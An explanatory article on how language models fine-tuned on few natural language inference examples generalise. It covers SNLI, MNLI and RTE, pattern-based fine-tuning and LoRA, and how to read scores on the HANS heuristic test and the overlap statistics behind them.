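# How language models fine-tuned on a few examples of natural language inference generalise, and what the HANS test shows

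## What are natural language inference, few-shot fine-tuning and out-of-domain testing?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The answer is labelled entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Computational linguists also call the task recognising textual entailment. They value it as a test because the right label can depend on almost any part of a sentence's meaning, such as its tense, its quantifiers, or who did what to whom.

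A language model can learn natural language inference from a few dozen labelled sentence pairs, well enough to get most new pairs from the same collection right. The same model may do no better than chance on pairs constructed differently. The best-known set of such pairs is HANS, a 2019 test on which simple word-matching rules give the wrong answer for half of the items. Understanding the gap between the two scores requires some knowledge of the data, the training methods and the scoring.

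### The labels and the training sets

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave crowd workers an example of each label. The premise was a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it may or may not be true of the photo. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

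The definitions don't always determine the label as clearly as in these examples. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" are a contradiction if they describe the same boat, but neutral if they may describe different boats. Bowman and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by having both sentences describe a single photo. Some disagreement remained. When five people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, all five agreed on only 58% of them, though at least three agreed on 98%.

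Their corpus, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), holds 570,152 pairs with three labels, 550,152 of them for training. Nearly all the premises are captions from an earlier crowdsourcing project, and about 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses, one per label for each premise. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same method to build MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), which has 433,000 pairs and the same three labels. Its premises come from ten kinds of existing American English text, including fiction, government documents and transcribed telephone conversations, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses.

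RTE is far smaller, with about 2,500 training pairs, and has only two labels, entailment and not-entailment. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) compiled it for *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks, by pooling the data of four older textual entailment competitions, whose organisers had drawn on news and Wikipedia text.

### Fine-tuning with a classifier head

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Its weights, or parameters, store what it has learned. The models discussed here have between about a hundred million and about thirty billion parameters. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the version that became standard.

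1. The premise and the hypothesis go into the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a separator between them and a special marker in front.
2. The network computes a vector for every token. The final vector of the front marker, $h$, represents the pair as a whole.
3. A new output layer, the classifier head, multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row per label. This gives one score per label.
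4. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials.
5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The training algorithm nudges $W$ and all the pretrained weights in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of examples.

Small samples are a problem in step 3 because $W$ starts out as random numbers, and 32 examples are not much data to learn it from. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that even a two-label task adds 2,048 new parameters to RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT with about 350 million parameters.

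### Fine-tuning with a pattern

A pretrained model already has an output layer that gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) uses this layer for classification. The method needs a pattern, which rewrites the input as text with a word to fill in, and a verbalizer, which assigns a word to each label. Researchers call this pattern-based or prompt-based fine-tuning.

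Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tune with the pattern "{premise} Question: {hypothesis} Yes or No?", where Yes stands for entailment and No for everything else. With the dogs filled in, the input becomes "Two dogs are running through a field. Question: There are animals outdoors. Yes or No?" Suppose the model now gives a probability of 0.06 to Yes as the next word, 0.02 to No, and the remaining 0.92 to all other words. The other words do not count. What matters is the share of Yes in the two that do:

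$$p(\text{entailment}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})} = \frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.02} = 0.75$$

Non-entailment gets the other 0.25, so the predicted label is entailment. (Schick and Schütze write the same calculation as a softmax over the raw scores of the label words.) The loss is calculated as before, so it is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, if entailment is the correct label. If it is not, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and the update changes the weights to make "No" more probable. Fine-tuning starts with no new or randomly initialised weights.

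When the task has three labels, researchers add the word "Maybe" for neutral. The pattern also has to suit the model. RoBERTa fills in blanks rather than continuing a text, so Gao and colleagues put the blank between the two sentences, as in "[premise]? [blank], [hypothesis]".

The difference is large on small samples. With 16 SNLI examples per label, Gao and colleagues got an average accuracy of 77.2% from RoBERTa-large with the pattern and 48.4% with a classifier head. Guessing would give about 33%. Accuracy depended a good deal on the wording, falling to 65.8% when the blank came at the end and to 60.6% when they shuffled the label words so that Maybe meant entailment, No meant neutral and Yes meant contradiction. The shuffled version still beat the classifier head by 12 points, so part of the advantage probably comes from reusing a trained output layer, whatever the words mean.

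The gap between fine-tuning with a pattern and fine-tuning with a classification head nearly closes with more data. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) trained the same model on 512 SNLI examples per label and got 88.1% accuracy with a pattern and 86.5% with a head.

### LoRA and in-context learning

Full fine-tuning of a model with 30 billion weights produces 30 billion new numbers to store for every task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weight matrices and training a small correction to add to some or all of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix holds about a million numbers, while thin matrices of 1,024 by 8 and 8 by 1,024 hold 16,384 in total, or 1.6% as many.

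In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. With 16 RTE pairs and a pattern, LoRA gave very similar accuracy to training all the weights. A classifier head did worse overall than either. Boglioni and colleagues use LoRA throughout, and on this evidence that choice alone should not make their results differ from those of full fine-tuning.

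In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The prompt contains several labelled pairs, each written in the pattern with its answer, and then the test pair without an answer. As above, the probabilities of Yes and No at the end of the prompt give the label. The prompt for every test pair has to include all the examples, so the maximum input length limits how many there can be. For OPT the limit is 2,048 tokens, which 32 randomly chosen RTE pairs exceed. The results are also highly sensitive to the format and order of the examples.

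### How many examples are a few

"Few-shot" has no fixed meaning, and papers count examples differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues use 16 examples per label, which makes 48 pairs on a three-label task. Utama and colleagues also count per label and use 16 to 512 examples, or up to 1,536 pairs on MNLI. Schick and Schütze count in total, with training sets of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 examples. Mosbach and colleagues use 2 to 128 examples in total, divided evenly between two labels, so 16 examples are eight per label. Boglioni and colleagues train on 32, 64 or 128 examples but don't specify whether these are totals or counts per label.

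The training is tiny by any of these counts. Mosbach and colleagues go through their sample 40 times in batches of 32, which makes 160 weight updates for 128 examples. With so little data, the results depend heavily on which pairs are in the sample, so researchers repeat each experiment on several random draws. Gao and colleagues use five, and Mosbach and colleagues use ten.

### In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy

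In-domain accuracy is the share of correct labels on held-out items from the dataset that supplied the training examples. Out-of-domain accuracy is the share of correct labels on a test set built differently for the same task. Many papers call this "out-of-distribution" accuracy.

Researchers choose how much a test must differ from the training data to count as out-of-domain, and a test that changes only the subject matter can miss most of the drop in accuracy. Williams and colleagues built an early version of the contrast between in-domain and out-of-domain tests into MNLI. The training pairs come from five of the ten genres, the "matched" test items from the same five, and the "mismatched" items from the other five. They trained ESIM, a neural network that predates BERT, on MNLI, and it scored 72.3% on the matched items and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The scores were so close perhaps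 because the same group of workers had written all the hypotheses under similar instructions. The same trained network scored only 60.7% on SNLI, which was collected separately, even though SNLI's sentences are shorter and simpler. ESIM trained on SNLI itself reached 86.7%.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that models generally reach near-human accuracy on held-out items, but that their performance declines quickly on other kinds of data. Most of the evidence it cites for this decline comes from BERT, now a small and old model. It also reports that RoBERTa's performance fell by only about 2% when it was tested on a different subfield of computer science, which fits the MNLI result.

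Mosbach and colleagues describe the kind of generalisation they study as generalisation under covariate shift. This means that the inputs change and the correct labelling rule does not. If $x$ is a sentence pair and $y$ its label, then

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

The test is informative because a model that had learned the actual rule would lose no accuracy under such a shift. The sentence pair about sinking boats shows how the second condition can fail. If one dataset's annotators label the pair a contradiction and another's label it neutral, a model that has learned the first convention perfectly will lose accuracy on the second dataset.

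### From three labels to two

SNLI and MNLI have three labels, while RTE and HANS have two, so researchers who train on one kind of dataset and test on the other must convert the labels. They can merge neutral and contradiction into a single non-entailment label, as Wang and colleagues did when they assembled RTE, or drop the neutral pairs and keep only entailment and contradiction.

Boglioni and colleagues drop neutral pairs because, they say, annotation policies differ between datasets. The agreement figures for SNLI give this some support. Bowman and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral. But dropping neutral pairs does not remove them from RTE, where any such pairs are already labelled not-entailment. It also leaves contradictions as the model's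 only training examples of No, although No is also the right answer for test items where the premise leaves the hypothesis open.

The choice between merging and dropping the neutral pairs also affects how to interpret a score. After merging, a program that always answers non-entailment gets 64.5% on MNLI, by the count of Mosbach and colleagues, and about 66% on SNLI. After dropping, the best constant answer on MNLI gets 51.2%. An in-domain accuracy of 65% on MNLI is therefore about the same as a constant answer after merging, but about 14 points above one after dropping. Mosbach and colleagues dropped the neutral pairs for their main experiments and report very similar results with merging.

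## What does HANS test, and how is its score read?

A model can answer an inference question correctly without working out what the sentences mean. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A reader recognises this by working out who paid whom, but a program that only checks whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise also answers "entailment". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the program still answers "entailment" because the words still match, but that answer is now wrong.

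*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but it follows from the premise in only half of the pairs.

### Three heuristics, one inside another

A heuristic is a shortcut rule that often gives the right answer without being a valid way to reach it. HANS targets three of them.

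| Heuristic | Rule: a premise entails... | A pair where the rule is right | A pair where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made only of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
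| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors." → "The banker ran." | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor." → "The senators ran." |

A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure, and a constituent is a group of words that forms one unit in it. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are next to each other but are not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the subject of "danced" is "the senator near the lawyer".

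The three heuristics are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. Whenever the constituent heuristic predicts entailment, the other two do as well, but the reverse does not hold. McCoy and colleagues still kept the three groups of items separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a constituent. A model that followed only the constituent heuristic would therefore fail on the constituent items but could still do well on the rest, while a model that followed the lexical overlap heuristic would fail in all three groups. McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn such heuristics because MNLI has many more pairs that fit them than pairs that contradict them.

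### How the items are made

A program generated the items from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for words. One of the subsequence templates is

$$\text{The } N_1 \; P \text{ the } N_2 \; V. \;\not\rightarrow\; \text{The } N_2 \; V.$$

where $N$ stands for a noun, $P$ for a preposition and $V$ for a verb. Filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates on which it is right and five on which it is wrong, and each template supplies 1,000 items. Three heuristics times ten templates times 1,000 makes 30,000 items. The 15,000 on which the heuristics are right form the entailment half, and the 15,000 on which they are wrong form the non-entailment half.

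Many of the templates in the entailment half closely resemble templates in the non-entailment half. Both halves contain passives, conjunctions, relative clauses and opening adverbs ("Certainly the lawyers resigned" for entailment, "Probably the artists saw the authors" for non-entailment). A model can't do well on these templates by, for example, labelling every passive as non-entailment. It has to take account of who did what, or which adverb is used. Sentences with subject and object swapped, however, occur only in the non-entailment half.

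Two controls rule out other explanations for a failure. The first is for plausibility. If HANS contained "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues took their core vocabulary from an earlier study in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every transitive verb, and they checked their additions by hand. The sentences are therefore about people such as judges, actors, bankers and senators, any of whom can advise or avoid any other.

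The other control concerns whether the model could have learned how each verb is used. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but recognising this requires knowing that a whole clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to test that on a model that had been trained on examples of "believed" only in phrases like "believed the man", so McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant constructions.

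This control makes the sentences stilted. "The tourists by the actor recommended the authors" is grammatical, but hardly anyone would write it. The items have also been public since 2019, so they may be in the pretraining data of newer models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) searched the pretraining data of two models they had trained themselves for runs of eight tokens shared with HANS, and found little or no overlap. Their result doesn't rule out overlap for models trained on other data.

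### Scoring a three-label model on HANS

McCoy and colleagues gave HANS only two labels because the difference between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for their items. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is true, since they may have helped each other. Strictly speaking, the label would be neutral. But most people will assume that only the judge helped, which would make the pair a contradiction under MNLI's loose definition.

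To score a three-label model, "Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) takes the label with the highest probability and counts both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Another method is to add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction before comparing. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the first method gives entailment and the second gives non-entailment, by 0.60 to 0.40. The two methods can disagree only when no label gets more than half of the probability. This almost never happened with the models in that study, so the choice made little difference. Merging neutral and contradiction before training also gave similar results.

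Mapping three labels onto two changes the score that guessing gets on each half of HANS. A model that picks one of three labels at random picks entailment a third of the time, so it gets 33% on the entailment half and 67% on the non-entailment half. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, point out this lean towards non-entailment and therefore report the average of the accuracies on the two labels. Because the halves are equally large, that average is the same as the overall accuracy, and the random model still gets 50%. Scores on a single half need more care, because 60% on the non-entailment half is above chance for a model that chooses between Yes and No but below chance for one that chooses among three labels.

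### The first results, from 2019

The original HANS results come from four models that have long since been overtaken, all trained on the whole of MNLI rather than on a few examples. The results are now useful mainly as history and as a baseline for later papers. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about their order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence of words. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, was the only one of the four pretrained on a large body of text.

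| Model | MNLI | Entailment half | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

(The figures for the entailment half and for HANS overall are averages of the group scores that McCoy and colleagues published.)

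A model that was only guessing would score near chance on both halves. Scores of 1% or 2% are far below chance, so the model must be consistently wrong, as it would be if it followed a rule. DA could not avoid this on some items, because it cannot distinguish sentences that contain the same words, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". ESIM could in principle have used word order, but did no better. SPINN's parse trees seem to have helped a little with the subsequence and constituent items.

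BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half averaged 12% but varied widely between templates. About 85% of its correct answers came from five of the fifteen templates, and it got nothing right on several others. The next table shows some of the constructions, with BERT's accuracy on matching items from the entailment half where there are any.

| Construction | Example from the non-entailment half | Accuracy when the hypothesis follows | Accuracy when it does not |
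|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist." → "The artist mentioned the senators." | (no such items) | 0% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers." → "The senators helped the managers." | 100% | 0% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." → "The presidents saw the tourists." | 77% | 39% |
| Clause after "because", "unless" and similar words | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor." → "The senators ran." | 100% | 50% |
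| Clause after a verb such as "knew" or "said" | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker." → "The lawyer saw the banker." | 99% | 22% |
| Opening adverb | "Probably the artists saw the authors." → "The artists saw the authors." | 100% | 8% |

BERT's 39% on conjunctions is one of its higher scores, but BERT also rejected 23% of the conjunction items where the hypothesis does follow. It therefore answered entailment for 77% of the hypotheses that follow and 61% of those that don't, a small difference. For clauses after words like "because" and "unless", the figures are 100% and 50%, so BERT was clearly picking up something about the words. But it still failed on some of these sentences. Given "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned", it accepted "The doctors resigned" essentially every time, although the sentence leaves open whether they did.

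### How people do on HANS

In the original study, crowd workers got 76% of HANS items right. Nangia and Bowman had earlier measured 92% on MNLI with workers from the same platform. HANS is therefore not trivially easy for people without training in linguistics, although Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) remark in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that people would consider it so. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97% on 114 test items each, which is good evidence that the labels are correct for someone who reads carefully.

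Some HANS items are hard because their sentences are easy to misread. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", a reader tends to take the doctors as the people being presented and has to backtrack at "arrived". Psycholinguists have found that people often keep the first, wrong reading in mind even after finishing such a sentence.

How the crowd workers' 76% divides matters more than the total. They got 75% of the entailed items right and 77% of the others. Had they relied on word overlap, they would have done very well on the entailed items and badly on the others, as all four models did. Their errors look more like lapses of attention or trouble with odd sentences, which can happen on any item. People found the same sentences difficult but scored about equally on both halves, so difficulty can't explain the models' lopsided scores.

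However, McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of their 200 workers for getting at least one control item wrong. Each worker judged 57 test items and ten controls. In five of the controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis was the premise with "not" added. The remaining workers spent an average of 8.9 seconds on each item, against 4.2 for those who were discarded. The 76% therefore describes fairly careful workers, and the figure for all 200 would probably be lower.

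The exclusions may partly explain the balance between 75% and 77%, because the controls catch anyone who always gives the same answer. But they would not catch a worker who relies on word overlap. Such a worker would correctly answer entailment when the two sentences are identical, and would have no reason to infer "The doctor did not see the lawyer" from "The doctor saw the lawyer", because it contains words that the first sentence lacks. The worker could therefore pass all ten controls, but would then lower the score on the non-entailment half. That score is, if anything, the higher of the two, so there can't have been many such workers.

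### What an overall score can hide

Write $e$ for the accuracy on the entailment half and $n$ for the accuracy on the non-entailment half. The halves are equally large, so the overall accuracy is

$$a = \frac{e + n}{2}.$$

A program that always answers entailment has $e = 100\%$ and $n = 0\%$, and scores 50%.

Suppose two models both score 59.3% overall. One scores 98% on the entailment half and 20.6% on the non-entailment half, so it follows the heuristics on most examples. The other scores 59.3% on both halves. It does poorly on these sentences, but it favours neither answer and its scores show no sign of the heuristics. The two models would need quite different remedies, but the overall score doesn't distinguish them, so the halves have to be reported separately.

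The overall score does measure something that the two models share. A model with accuracy $n$ on the non-entailment half wrongly answers entailment on the remaining $1 - n$, and the formula above can be rewritten as

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e - (1 - n)}{2}.$$

So a model's score differs from 50% by half the gap between how often it answers entailment when that is correct and how often it does so when that is wrong. In the illustration, the gap is 18.6 points for both models (98 − 79.4 and 59.3 − 40.7). A model whose answers are unrelated to the correct label has a gap of zero and scores 50%, whichever answer it gives more often.

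The same thing happens with real models. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) fine-tunes BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and reports HANS accuracy by group. BERT-base scores 52.4% overall, about the same as in 2019. RoBERTa-base scores 74.5% overall, with more than 97% on the entailment half and about 50% on the non-entailment half. Within the non-entailment half, it gets 80.5% of the lexical overlap items right, 30.2% of the subsequence items and 40.7% of the constituent items. It mostly takes word order into account, but still tends to predict entailment when the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise.

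When a paper doesn't report accuracy on each half of HANS, you can calculate it from the overall accuracy $a$ and the share $s$ of items on which the model answered entailment. Accuracy is $e = a + s - 0.5$ on the entailment half and $n = a - s + 0.5$ on the non-entailment half. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI. The model scored 52% on HANS and answered entailment on 94.7% of the items, so its accuracy was about 97% on the entailment half and 7% on the other.

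Without either piece of information, a change in the overall score is hard to interpret. For example, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model prompted with a few examples. The model's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.3% to 54.9% when the researchers amplified some components that help it process sentence structure. The model may have got better at using structure. Or it may have been strongly biased towards one answer, and the change weakened that bias, so that distinctions it was already making began to show in its answers.

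The second possibility is real. Smith and colleagues changed their model's HANS score without changing its weights. The model got 70.2% when prompted with two solved examples, and 73% when both examples had the same label. It reached 78.6% with more examples and a shifted decision threshold (the probability above which an answer counts as non-entailment).

Min and colleagues found a case where a higher HANS score came with worse inference. They asked GPT-4o to judge the HANS pairs, first from the sentences alone and then with a graph of each sentence's meaning added. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, and the model answered non-entailment on 1,759 more items, about 6% of the test. By the formulas above, accuracy rose by about 11 points on the non-entailment half and fell by about one on the entailment half. On MNLI, the same graphs also made GPT-4o reject more hypotheses, but its accuracy fell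 from 91% to 75%. Min and colleagues conclude that the graphs had exaggerated small differences in wording, which raises the score on a test where half of the near-identical pairs are not entailments.

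## Why can lexical and syntactic heuristics carry in-domain scores?

In 2019 BERT labelled 84% of MNLI's test pairs correctly and still failed on most HANS items where word overlap misleads. It could do both because MNLI contains very few such pairs. McCoy and colleagues searched its 392,702 training pairs for hypotheses that fit one of the three heuristics and counted how often the label was entailment.

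| Heuristic | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

(Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it.)

The lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong label for 261 pairs, or 0.07% of the training set. A model that followed the heuristic and labelled all the other pairs correctly would score 99.93% on that set.

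The training loss gives a model just as little reason to drop the rule. Suppose a model can't tell the 2,419 full-overlap pairs apart and gives each of them the same probability of entailment, 0.892, which is the share that are entailments. With neutral and contradiction merged, its average loss on these pairs is

$$-(0.892 \ln 0.892 + 0.108 \ln 0.108) \approx 0.34.$$

These pairs are only 0.6% of the data and add about 0.002 to the average loss over the whole training set. Learning to separate the 261 from the 2,158 could therefore lower the average loss by at most that amount. For comparison, a model that gives every pair a one-in-three chance of being an entailment has an average loss of 0.64.

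By the same counts, the strict rules can't explain much of an 84% score. The 2,158 pairs on which full overlap gives the right answer are under 2% of MNLI's entailments. Most of the score must come from real inference or from cues that cover more pairs, such as partial overlap and telltale words in the hypothesis. The strict heuristics persist mainly because they do not noticeably lower the score.

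### How much counter-evidence MNLI holds

A model could get 133 of the 261 counterexamples right without giving up the overlap rule. In these pairs the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". The model could use a second shortcut, answering contradiction whenever a negation disappears, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. The other 128 pairs include one with the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", where only the word order shows that the inference fails.

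Other researchers have counted more counterexamples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 non-entailed MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found 782 in a subset of about 66,000 pairs, so by their definition the full set holds at least that many. The counts probably differ because of details such as how punctuation and repeated words are handled. A looser definition should also find more supporting pairs, so the rule's accuracy is unlikely to fall below 75%, which is what 2,158 supporting pairs and 727 counterexamples would give.

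Non-entailed pairs with high word overlap are rare, but they affect what a model learns from the full dataset. Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed pairs by overlap and deleted them, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model they tested, while deleting the same number of random pairs did not cause a comparable drop. Once they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Only 727 of the non-entailed pairs had full overlap, so the models must also have been learning from pairs in which most but not all of the words match.

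BERT-base learned to handle non-entailed pairs with high word overlap slowly, as their small effect on the loss would suggest. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it on all of MNLI, its accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving after about five passes through the data, but its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap kept improving until about the tenth.

### What a sample of 128 pairs contains

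In few-shot fine-tuning the model sees hardly any of this evidence. If each of 128 training pairs is a random draw from MNLI, the expected number that support the lexical overlap heuristic is 128 × 2,158 / 392,702, or about 0.7. The expected number that contradict it is 0.09, and the chance of drawing at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{261}{392{,}702}\right)^{128} \approx 0.08.$$

About 45% of such samples contain no full-overlap pair of either kind. The next table adds a smaller sample and a sample of 1,536 pairs, the largest Utama and colleagues drew from MNLI.

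| Pairs in the sample | Expected supporting pairs | Expected contradicting pairs | Chance of any contradicting pair | The same chance, by the count of 727 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2% | 6% |
| 128 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 8% | 21% |
| 1,536 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 64% | 94% |

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally likely to enter the sample. Drawing equal numbers per label barely changes the result, because MNLI's three labels are almost equally common. Dropping the neutral pairs raises the expected number of supporting pairs in a sample of 128 to about 1.05, and could raise the expected number of contradicting pairs to at most 0.13.

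The dataset matters more. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. At those rates, a random sample of 128 SNLI pairs should contain, on average, between three and four that support the heuristic and 0.17 that go against it. A small SNLI sample therefore nearly always contains some direct support for the heuristic, while a small MNLI sample often contains no evidence about it.

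Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a pattern on 32 MNLI examples per label. The model then answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS item, with 98.3% accuracy on the entailment half and 3.3% on the other, compared with 57.5% and 53.1% before fine-tuning. Yet it had barely begun to learn the task, with only 46.9% accuracy on MNLI. More than half of random samples of that size contain no full-overlap pair, so BERT probably applied something it had learned from other pairs to the full-overlap pairs in HANS.

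Pretraining alone doesn't seem to cause the bias, since BERT's answers were nearly balanced before fine-tuning, and Utama and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large also relied on the heuristic less before fine-tuning. The more likely cause is the looser link between overlap and entailment, which can appear even in a small sample. Rajaee and colleagues tried to remove that link by drawing examples evenly from four levels of overlap. With 64 examples per label, accuracy on the non-entailment half rose from 1.1% to 35.1%, but with 16 it fell from 34.4% to 9.3%. This is weak evidence either way, because each setting had only three runs and the results varied widely between them.

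### Partial overlap

Partial word overlap is linked to entailment in MNLI. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, measured overlap as the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In a sample of 2,750 MNLI pairs, the average was 25% for entailment, 17% for contradiction and 15% for neutral. The difference is modest, but it applies to the whole dataset, not just 0.6% of it.

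McCoy and colleagues suspected that counterexamples were scarce because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, but results from Vania and colleagues complicate this explanation. They also built datasets in which a program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia and people only chose the label. In the news pairs, the average overlap was 47% for entailment and about 22% for the other two labels, a much wider gap than in MNLI. Sentences with the same meaning tend to share words, whoever wrote them.

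High overlap doesn't go with entailment in every dataset, though. *XNLIeu* (2024), which introduced inference data in Basque, found that entailments had the highest overlap among pairs translated from English. In pairs that Basque speakers wrote from scratch, contradictions overlapped with their premises about as much as entailments did, and only neutral hypotheses differed. In SNLI, high overlap is better evidence that a pair isn't a contradiction than that it is an entailment. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) counted 8.5% contradictions, and the rest included neutral pairs as well as entailments.

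To study how fine-tuned models use partial overlap, Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and tested them on SNLI examples sorted by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise.

| Hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
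| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Some, but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

From the bottom of the table to the second row, the models gradually predict entailment more often as overlap rises. At full overlap, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs then drops from 83% to 13%, which is too sudden for a gradual tendency to explain. Perhaps the models rely heavily on the word that doesn't match. If the premise is about two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis is about two women in wheelchairs, the word "women" is enough to show that the inference fails. At full overlap there is no new word, and only the structure of the sentence can show this. Some of the drop may also be due to wrong labels, since non-entailed pairs with full overlap are rare in SNLI and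 Rajaee and colleagues warn that such small groups contain noisy examples.

The table also shows the opposite error. BERT wrongly rejects over 40% of the hypotheses that follow from their premises but have little overlap with them. HANS can't be used to detect this error, because all of its hypotheses have full overlap.

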